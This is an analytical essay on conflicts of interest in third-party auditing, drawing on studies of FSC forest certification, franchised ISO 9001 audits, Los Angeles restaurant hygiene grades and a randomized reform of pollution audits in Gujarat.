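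### What auditors ask managers to fix

In *Does Forest Certification in Developing Countries Have Environmental Benefits?* (2017), Blackman, Raimondi and Cubbage analysed 1,162 corrective action requests from 35 Mexican forests, about 33 per forest. Most concerned minor procedural matters, and the requests dealt more with social, economic and legal issues than with environmental changes in the forest. The pattern may differ elsewhere. Isman cites an analysis of 110 Brazilian audit summaries from 2016 in which environmental issues were among the most common subjects, along with community relations and workers' rights.

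Social and legal rules are part of the standard, so auditors who enforce them are doing their job. The low cost of most corrections is more telling. Isman read 20 randomly chosen audits that had found major violations, 35 in all. Managers could correct most of them cheaply, for example by buying missing protective clothing for loggers. About a third needed a medium-sized investment, such as studying a road's environmental impact before building it. Very few required the manager to cut less timber, which can mean losing more than $100,000 in income.

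Managers who log too much may rarely apply for certification. But auditors may overlook the breaches that would be most expensive to correct, or choose not to report them. Corrective action requests can't settle this, because they record only what the auditor chose to write down.

Auditors also have some freedom in interpreting the standard. *Shaping the implementation of the FSC standard* (Piketty and Garcia Drigo, 2018) examined this in Brazil, using certifiers' rules and 250 audit reports from 2005 to 2017. Brazilian auditors must verify about 200 indicators on average, according to Forests, Trees and Agroforestry's *Scientists urge revision of sustainable forest product certification indicators*. Some indicators leave no room for interpretation, but auditors interpret others differently in the field. Garcia Drigo told the forestry research centre CIFOR that forests can be certified "even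 with failures or imperfections" because the standard is so hard to meet in full.

That is defensible if managers go on to correct the failures. *Making international standards more credible*, a later brief by Piketty, Garcia-Drigo and colleagues (2019), adds that auditors have limited time because audits are expensive. It recommends indicators that leave less to interpretation. According to the summary by its publisher, CIRAD, it also says that audits should stop repeatedly accepting the same breach, even a minor one. The one-year rule should prevent this, but a manager might satisfy it by correcting a fault before the deadline and then letting it return.

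ASI's own checks may once have encouraged certifiers to put more effort into procedures than into examining the forest. Preferred by Nature, a certifier, describes an older survey in which only about 5 per cent of the corrections that ASI demanded from certifiers directly concerned performance on the ground.

### Strict and lenient certifiers

Isman collected audit results from 2015 to 2019 for regions that hold about a third of FSC's forest certificates. A quarter of the 3,810 audits reported at least one major violation, and 2 per cent reported five or more. After adjusting for differences between forests, Isman estimates that the most lenient certifier reported about a third as many major violations as the strictest. The two certifiers that ASI partly suspended between 2011 and 2020 were both among the three most lenient, which is some evidence that the estimates reflect real differences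 in strictness.

Certifiers also reported 121 per cent more major violations in audits that ASI inspected than in similar audits it did not. ASI inspected about 3 per cent of the audits, either by attending or by visiting the forest afterwards to compare results. At face value, an ordinary audit reports only about 45 of every 100 major violations that the same certifier would report under inspection. The true figure could be higher, since ASI may pick forests where it expects trouble for reasons missing from Isman's data, and auditors may be unusually severe when someone is checking them. But unless those two effects explain most of the difference, auditors are leaving out breaches they can find.

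Certifiers also reported 29 per cent fewer violations when they worked 10,000 kilometres further from their headquarters. Isman suggests that weaker quality control may be the reason. If so, it would be a problem for any certifier that expands quickly into distant countries.

Forest managers appear to value leniency. From their choices of certifier, Isman estimates that they would pay over $4,000 more, about 40 per cent of the average fee, for one that reported one standard deviation fewer violations. They would pay a similar amount to avoid changing certifier, and only about 3 per cent changed in any year, so managers probably shop for certifiers mostly when a forest first joins the scheme. Managers of forests with more expected violations didn't have a clearly stronger preference for leniency.

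Isman also simulated what would happen if ASI suspended the most lenient certifier. Almost 6 per cent fewer forests would take part, but the total number of violations reported, and so presumably corrected, would rise by 2.5 per cent. Raising the minimum strictness would also increase the total at first, but the total would then fall as more forests dropped out. It would return to its present level when the minimum was about 250 per cent higher than now, and any further increase would leave it lower. The simulation gives every major violation the same weight, so missing protective clothing counts as much as illegal logging. If stricter certifiers are especially good at finding serious breaches, suspending lenient ones would do more good than the simulation shows.

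### Did certification save trees?

Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018), in *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?*, matched certified forests in Mexico with similar uncertified ones and compared how deforestation changed in each group. For example, if yearly tree loss fell from 0.6 to 0.4 per cent after certification, and from 0.6 to 0.5 per cent in the matched forests over the same years, the comparison would attribute only half of the 0.2-point drop to certification, because the matched forests improved by 0.1 points without it.

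The Mexican study detected no effect of certification on deforestation. The 2015 version looked for effects at different times and in different groups of forests and found none, though according to that version certification may still have improved forest management in other ways. In Isman's review, most studies comparing similar forests found no significant effect. Exceptions include Miteva and colleagues (2015) and Tritsch and colleagues (2020).

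Lax audits could explain these results, but so could the kind of forest that seeks certification. If a well-run forest loses 0.2 per cent of its trees a year both before and after a careful auditor certifies it, the certificate is accurate but has no effect on deforestation. Certification may also attract forests that nobody was likely to clear, leaving little deforestation to prevent. Much of the standard, such as the rules on workers' rights, has no visible effect on tree cover.

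Evidence from Mexico casts doubt on the idea that well-run forests were the ones to join. Isman lists the Mexican study among those in which forests that were later certified had not been losing fewer trees than others before certification. They may still have been better in ways that tree cover doesn't show. To find out whether auditors gave false passes, researchers would need to recheck certified forests against the standard itself.

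Sometimes the standard is the problem. According to Doremus's dissertation on FSC in Central Africa, auditors set each forest's harvesting targets relative to its manager's existing practices, and firms gamed that starting point. A firm that looks worse at the start presumably gets an easier target, so even strict enforcement may change little.

In 2014 FSC changed its standard to require certified forests to keep at least 80 per cent of their intact forest landscapes, large areas that people have barely disturbed, in their natural state. Isman and co-authors compared concessions before and after the change, with and without such landscapes, and found indications that the new rule helped to preserve the landscapes in certified forests. They couldn't identify how, because tree loss inside the landscapes didn't fall. In Russia, concessions with intact landscapes also became less likely than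 others to obtain or keep a certificate.

### Illegal timber and the certifiers' defence

Earthsight reported in 2020 that wood illegally logged in certified Ukrainian forests had reached Ikea's suppliers. In a reply that Earthsight reproduces, FSC cited corruption and weak law enforcement in Ukraine. It said that it investigates reports of illegal acts, suspends or terminates certificates when it can substantiate the reports, and expels companies in extreme cases. Earthsight answered that FSC was failing to act against the certifiers that had issued the certificates.

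That criticism is only partly fair. According to Isman, FSC did later ask ASI to check a certifier's performance. ASI had already barred one large certifier from Brazil after a suspension in 2011, and in December 2024 it suspended another over the ghost audits. But the certifier Isman found most lenient, which Earthsight and other campaigners had accused of missing illegal logging, was still issuing FSC certificates in 2019.

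The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) made a much broader accusation in March 2023, after a nine-month investigation by reporters from 28 countries. Large auditing firms had ignored or failed to recognise serious environmental damage by more than 340 clients, according to ICIJ's *About the Deforestation Inc. investigation*. ICIJ reports that the firms had approved products linked to deforestation and to logging in conflict zones, and that some of the wood ended up in yacht decks and expensive furniture.

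So many cases in so many countries are hard to blame on a few bad auditors. But the 340 problems are only those that were discovered, among clients of firms that work for several schemes, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate for FSC. Some of the damage may also have been allowed by the standard or have happened after a sound audit.

Certifiers point to the checks on their work. SCS, a large American certifier, says in *Forest Management Certifications* that its quality control staff review every audit and that accreditors often audit forests themselves and raise any mistakes they find. Internal review can catch a badly argued report but is much less likely to catch a breach the auditor never wrote down. An accreditor's visit could catch one, but ASI inspected only about 3% of the audits in Isman's data.

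Wood Central's *Will FSC Act on the Multi-Billion Dollar ‘Fraud’ in its Scheme?* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Earthsight alleged $10–30 billion of fraud tied to certified products. Lesprom's *FSC defends integrity amid criticism, cites blockchain tracing and 2024 Eurasia probe* reports that FSC pointed to a new tracing platform and to four certificate holders it had blocked after checking birch plywood. Soil Association's *FSC General Assembly 2025* (2025) describes a planned assessment of the costs and effects of requiring every certified company to record the volumes it trades. Until FSC has such records, Earthsight's estimate will be hard to confirm or refute.

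### Competition from other labels

A forest manager who finds FSC too strict can choose a different label. FSC's main rival is the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which endorses many national schemes. Industry support for a less demanding rival could lead FSC to lower its standard.

The written rules moved in the opposite direction. Judge-Lord, McDermott and Cashore (2020), in *Do Private Regulations 'Ratchet Up?'*, compared FSC in the United States with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which the American forest industry's trade association founded. Both programmes became more prescriptive, FSC more so. FSC's new requirements were also more likely to cost companies money, while many of the industry programme's new requirements, such as those on training and public reporting, might even benefit companies.

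The comparison covers what the standards require, so audits could have become more lenient even as the rules became stricter. Costlier rules give managers more reason to look for a lenient certifier. It would be hard to compare the quality of FSC and PEFC audits because, as Isman notes, only FSC publishes audit results. PEFC has also faced complaints. ICIJ reported concerns that nobody was enforcing the standards of a Malaysian scheme that PEFC endorses.

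### Who chooses and pays the certifier

FSC's members have debated for years whether clients should choose and pay their own certifiers. In 2017 the Rainforest Alliance, then one of FSC's certifiers, opposed a motion on the subject, Motion 61. Coe (2017), the Alliance's quality assurance manager, argued in *Can CBs deliver independent audits?* that certifiers already rotate auditors and can compete on quality. Coe warned that small certifiers might lose the predictable business they need if an outside body matched certifiers with clients. Coe also endorsed the view that auditors who know a client work more efficiently. That may well be true, but in the study of factory audits by Short and colleagues, teams with a returning auditor recorded fewer violations.

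Coe proposed milder changes, such as guidelines on audit days and standard report templates that would help ASI spot trends. The members eventually passed an amended motion that asked only for an independent review of threats to the integrity of audits. It won 83 per cent of the vote, including 65 per cent of the economic chamber, according to FSC's *Report on Result of Motions voted on at the 2017 General Assembly* (2017).

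Earthsight, which saw the resulting report, says the report acknowledged the threat from clients paying certifiers and recommended research into how widespread the problem was. When members discussed it in 2021, FSC said reform might raise costs and attract few participants, and the meeting ended without resolving the issue. Isman's estimates give FSC some reason to worry about participation, but they also imply that somewhat stricter auditing would do more good than harm. Experiments in which someone other than the client assigns and pays the auditor offer more direct evidence.

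More recent reforms have focused on how certifiers work. FSC's *General Requirements for Certification Bodies* (2025) introduces a risk-based approach to some checks and a new system for closing breaches, which certifiers must adopt by 31 March 2027. Certifiers were the largest group to comment on the draft, making up 27 of the 98 respondents. A motion for FSC's 2025 assembly (FSC, 2025) called for better training of forest auditors at a cost clients could afford. Clients still choose their certifiers under the new rules. For example, if a certifier gives up its accreditation for a country, its clients there have six months to find another.

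## Do franchisees audit worse than a certifier's own staff?

A franchisee audits under the name of a certifier that doesn't own it. It may be lenient because it is afraid of losing the client to a rival. It may also be lenient because the certifier can't easily see its work, and because it bears only part of the harm if it damages the certifier's name. A market can have either problem without the other. Two certifiers that use only their own staff can compete fiercely, while a franchisee may be the only certifier in its country.

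In the earlier example of 50 licensees sharing a mark, leniency towards one client gained a licensee $6,000 and cost it only $2,000 in expected damage, because the harm to the name was shared. The size of the gain depends on rivalry. If a franchisee in the same position had few rivals, and strictness was only a quarter as likely to lose it the client, leniency would gain it $1,500. That is less than the $2,000 in expected damage, so the franchisee would stay strict.

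A certifier's own staff can be lenient too. An auditor on a fixed salary gains little from keeping a client, but a branch manager with a sales target may be almost as tempted as a franchisee to keep one by going easy on it.

### Franchisees in the UNIDO visits

The most direct evidence comes from the visits to ISO 9001 certificate holders in Asia. UNIDO divided the companies into clients of local certifiers, of foreign certifiers' local branches, and of foreign certifiers' franchisees. The franchisees' clients did poorly compared with both other groups.

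Franchisees and local certifiers are both local businesses and probably recruit auditors from the same pool. One difference is that a local certifier owns the name on its certificates and suffers most of the damage if buyers stop trusting it. The result of comparing the two therefore fits the idea that franchisees take less care to protect a name they don't own.

The difference could also have other causes. UNIDO showed the result as a bar chart of the grades in each group, without testing whether chance could explain the difference or adjusting for the kinds of clients each group had. Companies with fewer than 250 employees generally did worse on the visits than larger ones. Suppose 10 per cent of small companies and 4 per cent of large ones are unsatisfactory, whoever certifies them. A franchisee with 80 per cent small clients will then have 8.8 per cent unsatisfactory clients, while a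 branch with 30 per cent small clients will have 5.8 per cent, even if its auditors are no better.

Differences between countries could distort the comparison in the same way. India had a long history of standardisation, while Bhutan, the Maldives and Nepal had no accreditor of their own. If franchisees were more common where companies had less experience with quality systems, the franchisees' clients would look worse for that reason alone.

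The visits were also voluntary, and more than half of the companies contacted didn't take part. The real difference is larger than the chart suggests if weak clients of franchisees were especially likely to refuse, and smaller if weak clients of branches were. UNIDO's result is a good reason to be suspicious of franchised audits, but it can't show how much worse they are or whether franchising is the cause.

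### A cleaner test in restaurants

Restaurant chains allow a better comparison, because many run some outlets themselves and franchise others under the same name. *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) uses 127,111 hygiene inspections of 24,304 restaurants in Los Angeles County between July 1995 and December 1998. Inspectors started from 100 and deducted a set number of points for each fault, such as 5 for food at the wrong temperature and 3 for evidence of cockroaches.

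Until January 1998 customers almost never saw the scores, and the county didn't fine restaurants for poor hygiene. After a television exposé, the county began giving restaurants a letter-grade card to display in the window.

A company-owned Burger King and a franchised one should cost about the same to keep clean, and customers can't tell them apart. A franchisee that cleans less keeps all the savings but shares the damage to the brand's reputation with other outlets. Economists call this free-riding. Once each outlet displays its own hygiene grade, customers can avoid the dirty one and still trust the rest of the chain, so franchisees should have less reason to free-ride.

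| Chain | Company-owned, before cards | Franchised, before cards | Company-owned, after cards | Franchised, after cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chains | 82.9 | 81.8 | 92.7 | 92.9 |
| Burger King | 87.0 | 82.1 | 94.0 | 94.1 |
| El Pollo Loco | 82.7 | 77.8 | 93.2 | 92.2 |
| KFC | 81.5 | 78.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 |
| Jack in the Box | 83.6 | 82.1 | 94.8 | 93.2 |
| Taco Bell | 85.4 | 85.4 | 95.3 | 95.6 |
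| McDonald's | 81.1 | 81.8 | 91.5 | 92.7 |

Burger King fits the theory closely. Its franchised outlets scored nearly 5 points lower than its company-owned ones before the cards and about the same afterwards. But franchised McDonald's and Taco Bell outlets were no dirtier than company-owned ones even before the cards, and the gap at Jack in the Box didn't close. Franchising seems to have hurt hygiene in some chains but not in others, perhaps because some supervised their franchisees better.

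The average effect was small. After allowing for differences such as location and type of food, Jin and Leslie estimate that franchised outlets scored about 0.6 points lower than company-owned ones before the cards were introduced, while two inspections of the same restaurant typically differed by 8.8 points. Franchised outlets also improved by 1.1 points more when the cards arrived. But when Jin and Leslie adjusted for the city and each restaurant's later scores, the gap before the cards shrank to less than 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

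Scores from restaurants that changed hands before the cards were introduced only partly fit the theory. The average score of 34 outlets that went from a franchisee to the company rose from 79.6 to 80.9, as the theory predicts. But the average of 20 outlets that went from the company to a franchisee rose more, from 78.9 to 83.2. Jin and Leslie suggest that new owners of either kind tend to make improvements, which may not last.

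Distance from head office may have mattered too. Before the cards, chains with a larger share of their American outlets in Los Angeles had cleaner restaurants there, which Jin and Leslie attribute to easier supervision. Isman found that forest certifiers reported fewer violations far from their headquarters, so distance may also make audits harder to supervise, whether or not a franchisee carries them out.

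### How far the restaurant evidence applies to audits

The restaurant study makes it more plausible that franchisees free-ride on a certifier's name. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over, because the temptation to cut corners is probably stronger in auditing. A restaurant franchisee that neglects its kitchen saves money but risks driving its own customers away. If a franchised auditor skips half of an audit, it also saves money, and the client may prefer the easier audit.

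Franchised restaurants were still cleaner than most. They averaged 81.8 before the cards, compared with 76.8 for all restaurants, about nine in ten of which didn't belong to a chain. In the UNIDO visits, by contrast, franchisees' clients did worse than those of local certifiers. This may be because restaurant chains have more to fear from their customers and so supervise franchisees more closely. Diners who get ill at one outlet may avoid the whole chain, but few buyers in UNIDO's survey had ever complained to a certifier. The certifiers' franchisees could also have had worse results because they served different kinds of clients.

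The grade cards suggest a remedy that doesn't require a certifier to buy out its franchisees. An accreditor could back-check a sample of each local office's clients and publish the results by office, so that a bad franchisee would mainly damage its own business. This would work only if buyers looked at the results. Diners saw a card on the way into the restaurant, but most buyers in UNIDO's survey didn't even check certificates for an accreditor's logo.

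### A certificate issued weeks before a fire

SA8000 is a standard for working conditions, including safety. In August 2012 RINA, an Italian certifier, issued an SA8000 certificate to the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi after a local subcontractor audited it. On 11 September a fire at the factory killed more than 250 workers, many of whom couldn't escape because windows were barred and exits were locked. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately, but that doesn't excuse the audit, because workers need a way out however a fire starts.

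The certificate looks like a false pass with terrible consequences, but we can't tell from this case whether the subcontractor was to blame. A factory can unlock its doors for an announced audit, which might fool the certifier's own staff too, although barred windows are harder to hide. Researchers would need to compare how often subcontractors and certifiers' own staff miss blocked exits in similar factories to find out whether using subcontractors makes such failures more likely.

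SA8000's accreditor, Social Accountability Accreditation Services (SAAS), later added a check that doesn't depend on the subcontractor. By 2016 UNIDO listed SAAS among the bodies that had adopted short visits to certified sites to supplement their usual oversight. The fire may have prompted this, although the IAF was also promoting such visits at the time. A visit made without the original auditor could reveal a blocked exit that the audit report left out, but this would be less likely if the factory knew the date in advance.

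### What the IAF's rule requires

The IAF was slow to act on franchisees. It was starting a project on the subject when UNIDO published its Asian results in 2012, and in 2016 a task force was still studying what to do. Members approved a rule, IAF MD 23, in February 2018, and it took effect in May 2019.

Accreditors often didn't know where certifiers were working. A certifier usually covers its offices around the world with a single accreditation from its home country, and local accreditors were often unaware of foreign-accredited certifiers in their region. When UNIDO asked for information about certified companies, one large accreditor replied that it had no data readily available.

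MD 23 covers any firm that carries out or manages certification work for an accredited certifier under contract, provided the certifier owns no part of the firm. A franchisee is covered even if it is called a "representative". Read literally, the rule would let a certifier exempt a franchisee from MD 23 by buying a small stake in it, even though the franchisee's majority owner would have almost the same reasons to be lenient. Other accreditation rules would still apply.

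Before signing a contract, the certifier must assess the risks to impartiality, competence and consistency, and it must not sign if it can't manage them. An annex suggests checking the owners' links with consulting companies, their criminal records and why any earlier certifier stopped working with them. Links with consultants deserve particular attention because an owner who also runs a consultancy could be paid to prepare a client and then audit it.

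The certifier can delegate audits but must still supervise them. It must regularly audit the outside firm on site, covering everything the firm does in the certifier's name, and attend some of the firm's audits. The firm must report performance figures every year, give the accreditor access and get permission before subcontracting any of the work. MD 23 doesn't itself specify who must make the final decision to certify. Even a head office that keeps this decision may depend on a file written by the franchisee, and that file may leave out breaches.

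The accreditor's part begins with knowing that the outside firm exists. Certifiers must report all such firms and the markets they work in, and accreditors must pass this on to their local counterparts. The accreditor may then investigate if something looks wrong, for example:

- The number of certificates suddenly changes.
- The firm finds few or no breaches over a long period, such as a full certification cycle.
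- Auditors report systemic problems at a witnessed audit after finding none at earlier audits of the same client.

The last of these is a clever test because auditors may report more problems when an assessor is watching. A sudden jump in findings at a witnessed audit suggests that the auditors had been leaving problems out of unwitnessed ones. A client's system can also deteriorate between audits, so one jump proves little, but the same pattern at several clients would be hard to explain innocently.

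Another annex explains how to look for audits that never happened. Investigators can compare audit dates with travel receipts and hotel bills, ask clients how long the auditors stayed, and check whether the firm's tax and social security records match the amount of work it claims to have done. These checks should be good at exposing rubber-stamping but would be much less useful against checklist drift, because an auditor who spends two full days reading procedures will still have genuine records of the visit.

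The rule's main weakness is that it leaves so much to the certifier's judgement. It sets no minimum number of visits, and the certifier decides how often to audit the outside firm based on its own assessment of the risk. A certifier that earns fees from a busy franchisee has some reason to rate that risk as low. The investigative checks in the annex are only recommendations, and MD 23 sets no penalties of its own. The rule probably raises the chance of detection in the earlier formula for when leniency pays, but the increase could vary widely between certifiers.

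UNIDO's visits ended in 2015, four years before MD 23 took effect, so they can't show whether it improved franchised audits. UNIDO's 2016 guide suggested that certifiers make similar visits to their franchisees' clients, but MD 23 doesn't require such visits. A certifier could learn far more than the original chart shows by visiting a random sample of clients from its franchisees and its own branches, and comparing companies of similar size in the same country.

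## Does it help if the client no longer chooses and pays the auditor?

The IAF's rule makes certifiers supervise their franchisees, but clients still choose and pay their auditors. In 2009 and 2010, four economists and the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a more drastic reform. Half of the plants in their experiment no longer chose or paid their auditors. Independent engineers also checked some of the auditors' readings, and the auditors later earned more for being accurate. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent.

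### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to both the plant and the regulator. A plant that fails to submit an audit can lose its water and electricity. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile factories, that used private auditors.

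Plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors presumably didn't take all the samples. The rules for auditors nevertheless looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and limited each team to 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

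Nobody had much faith in the results. The regulator's review of the reports was mostly a formality, and companies sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator didn't follow up on them.

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly selected 233 for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

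- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically within two weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
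- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

To measure accuracy, the researchers gave each auditor a score for each pollutant:

score = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

If an auditor reported 140, the back-check found 200 and the standard deviation was 120, the score would be −0.5. A perfect match would score 0. The researchers averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then averaged the two results. One weakness of the published formula is that overstating one pollutant can cancel out understating another.

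Near the end of the second year, the engineering colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. Those visits made it possible to compare the two systems.

### A cluster just below the limit

The limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 73 per cent of plants were at 75 to 100 per cent of that limit and only 7 per cent were above it.

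The back-checks found only 19 per cent of plants just below the limit and 59 per cent above it. They would have found the same cluster as the audits if plants had really cleaned up just enough to pass, or if the regulator had set a limit that most could narrowly meet.

The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who was only protecting dirty clients would have no reason to make a clean plant look worse. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting a narrow pass was cheaper than taking a proper sample and documenting a very low reading. This suggests that auditors were making up readings rather than slightly lowering real ones.

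Plants knew when the auditor would visit but not when the back-checkers would, so some might have switched on their pollution controls just for the audit. That can't explain most of the gap, because plants in the reformed system also knew their audit dates, but their gap was much smaller.

### How much more honest the reports became

The table gives approximate rates for all the air and water pollutants together, calculated from the study's estimates.

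| System | Readings over the limit, according to back-checks | Readings over the limit, according to auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 44.3 per cent | 15.5 per cent |
| Reformed | 38.5 per cent | 33.1 per cent |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit, compared with about 5 per cent under the reformed system. If all the breaches they reported were real, auditors reported 35 per cent of breaches under the old system and 86 per cent under the reformed one.

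Some false reporting continued. For suspended particles, auditors in the reformed system still reported 39 per cent of plants as just below the limit, while back-checks found 14 per cent there. Under either system, about three in ten plants filed no audit in a typical year. Some had closed or said they were exempt, but others may have preferred to risk a penalty, and better auditors can do little to make plants file.

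### Which change made the difference?

Every plant in the reformed group got all the reforms together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. In the earlier formula for when leniency is profitable, assigning auditors to plants reduces *p*, the chance that a strict auditor loses the client, to almost zero. Back-checks raise *b*, the chance of getting caught. Paying auditors well raises *S*, the penalty, because a dishonest auditor could lose that work.

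Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test these partial versions.

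Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed system, so the improvement can't be due only to better auditors joining the scheme. These firms also seem to have already known how to measure pollution but lacked a reason to do it honestly. The gap between each firm's readings and the back-checks also narrowed under the reformed system, but that change could be due to chance.

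During the first year, reported pollution in the reformed group fell from season to season. When the bonus began, it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the trend, with no similar jump under the old system. The researchers infer that the bonus made auditors more accurate. That is reasonable, but they also reassigned auditors at the start of the year the bonus began, so a different mix of auditors may have contributed to the jump.

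Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks also helped. After they began at plants under the old system, audit firms that had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at those plants, even though the plants still chose and paid them. No similar evidence isolates the effect of random assignment, so the Gujarat study provides strong evidence for the package but little direct evidence for random assignment alone.

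### Less pollution, and what it cost

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

The regulator's penalties probably explain why. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 per cent of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, and in over 70 per cent when it was more than ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also account for much of the average effect. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

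The researchers ran a parallel test in which retired officials raised the number of government inspections from about two to about four a year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the researchers' funder, gives a preliminary estimate that this reduced pollution by about 0.1 standard deviations, a difference that could be due to chance. Better audits may have reduced pollution more than extra inspections did, but both estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

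The flat fee was 21,000 rupees more than plants usually paid, but an auditor who had previously measured nothing would have had to spend about 26,000 rupees more on travel, samples and laboratory work. On average, honest work at the new fee was slightly less profitable than inventing readings at the old one, so higher pay alone is unlikely to have produced the change. Duflo and colleagues put the total cost of back-checks, auditors' work and new pollution equipment at about $1,300 per plant, and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive, partly because the cost of reducing pollution includes only equipment.

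The money in the pool was raised for the study. A permanent scheme would need another source, most obviously a levy on the plants. A levy needn't restore the old conflict of interest, as long as a plant owes the same amount whatever its auditor finds.

### India's national rules

Duflo and colleagues recommended that Gujarat's regulator assign auditors at random, hire outsiders to back-check their work and change how they are paid. But their experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that the effects might weaken later, for example if back-checkers began colluding with auditors.

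India's national Environment Audit Rules, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) on 29 August 2025, now require auditors to be assigned to projects at random. But the rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company behind the project) among an auditor's tasks. Perhaps companies can choose their auditor only for voluntary audits, but the rules don't make this clear. If companies could also choose their auditor for compulsory audits, random assignment would lose most of its value.

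The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines. A designated agency must monitor and discipline auditors, but its listed duties don't include back-checking audits or paying bonuses for accuracy. Government inspections will continue, and an official's report overrides an auditor's when the two conflict. Inspectors could do much the same job as Gujarat's back-checkers if they visited a random sample of recently audited sites. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a post on the legal blog Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine auditors' credibility.

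The government gave the agency's role to the National Productivity Council on 18 March 2026, according to the council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. On 26 May the council was still telling auditors that application forms would be available soon, so the new system had not yet produced any results to judge.

### Rotation, fixed fees and approved lists

Milder reforms would be easier for many schemes to adopt. Gujarat's old system already had two, a limit on how long a firm could audit the same plant and a list of approved auditors, but auditors still reported 29 per cent of readings falsely. Reporting might have been even worse without these rules, but they clearly weren't enough.

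Mandatory rotation reduces how much an auditor can earn from keeping one client happy. If the $30,000 of future profit in the earlier example represents ten years of business, a three-year limit would cut it to $9,000 and reduce the gain from leniency from $6,000 to $1,800. But the client still chooses the next auditor, so a reputation for leniency can still bring in new clients. Three former heads of the American securities regulator supported mandatory rotation for the auditors of public companies before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, but the act didn't include it.

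Short and colleagues' study of factory audits gives modest support for rotating individual auditors, but a certifier can do this with its own staff while the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

Fixed fees stop auditors from cutting prices so low that they can't afford to do a proper audit. But auditors can still compete by being lenient, and car inspectors in New York seem to have done so even though the state fixed the price. Credit ratings suggest a similar problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. A fixed fee wouldn't remove an agency's incentive to win future business.

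Ending payment by the client without changing anything else may help a little. The 8 per cent difference between payers in the factory audits is far smaller than the change in Gujarat, though the suppliers in the factory audits had less power over their auditors to begin with.

A regulator's shortlist can keep out the worst auditors, but clients may still pick the most lenient of those who remain. In the earlier example of certifier shopping, the scheme stopped only 48 per cent of breaches when most clients in breach went to the laxer of two certifiers. Assigning clients to the two at random in equal numbers would raise that to 60 per cent, and removing the laxer certifier would raise it to 80 per cent. Removal is better if the regulator can tell which certifier is lax, but random assignment helps even if it can't.

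### What assignment might lose

Critics of assignment worry that auditors would lose their knowledge of a client. This matters less for a standard pollution test than for a complicated set of accounts, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. If it takes 30 hours, a three-year term reduces the time spent on it from 30 hours a year to an average of 10. A strict auditor would still not risk losing a renewal. A scheme can also draw only from auditors qualified in the client's industry, although a narrow field may have only two or three of them.

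Assignment also prevents a good auditor from winning more clients. Even Gujarat's old market seems to have rewarded accuracy a little, since there is some evidence that auditors known for it could charge more. The bonus replaced that incentive. The gap between the top and bottom rates was 17,500 rupees per audit, or 262,500 rupees (about $5,250) a year for a team with 15 plants.

A bonus like this is harder to design when audits rely on judgement. Gujarat's back-checkers could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet, but two honest ISO 9001 auditors may disagree about whether managers are committed to quality. Paying them to agree could encourage checklist drift, because auditors can most easily agree on whether a document exists.

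Companies might also put pressure on whoever assigns the auditors. In Gujarat the researchers assigned them by lottery and had no stake in whether a plant passed. FSC and Verra would be less reassuring in that role, since both earn more as their schemes grow. India's National Productivity Council belongs to the commerce and industry ministry, which has priorities other than strict audits, though that doesn't make the council biased. A public lottery leaves less room for favours than choosing auditors by hand, but someone still decides which auditors are eligible. A plant can also try to bribe an auditor it didn't choose, which is one reason to keep the back-checks.

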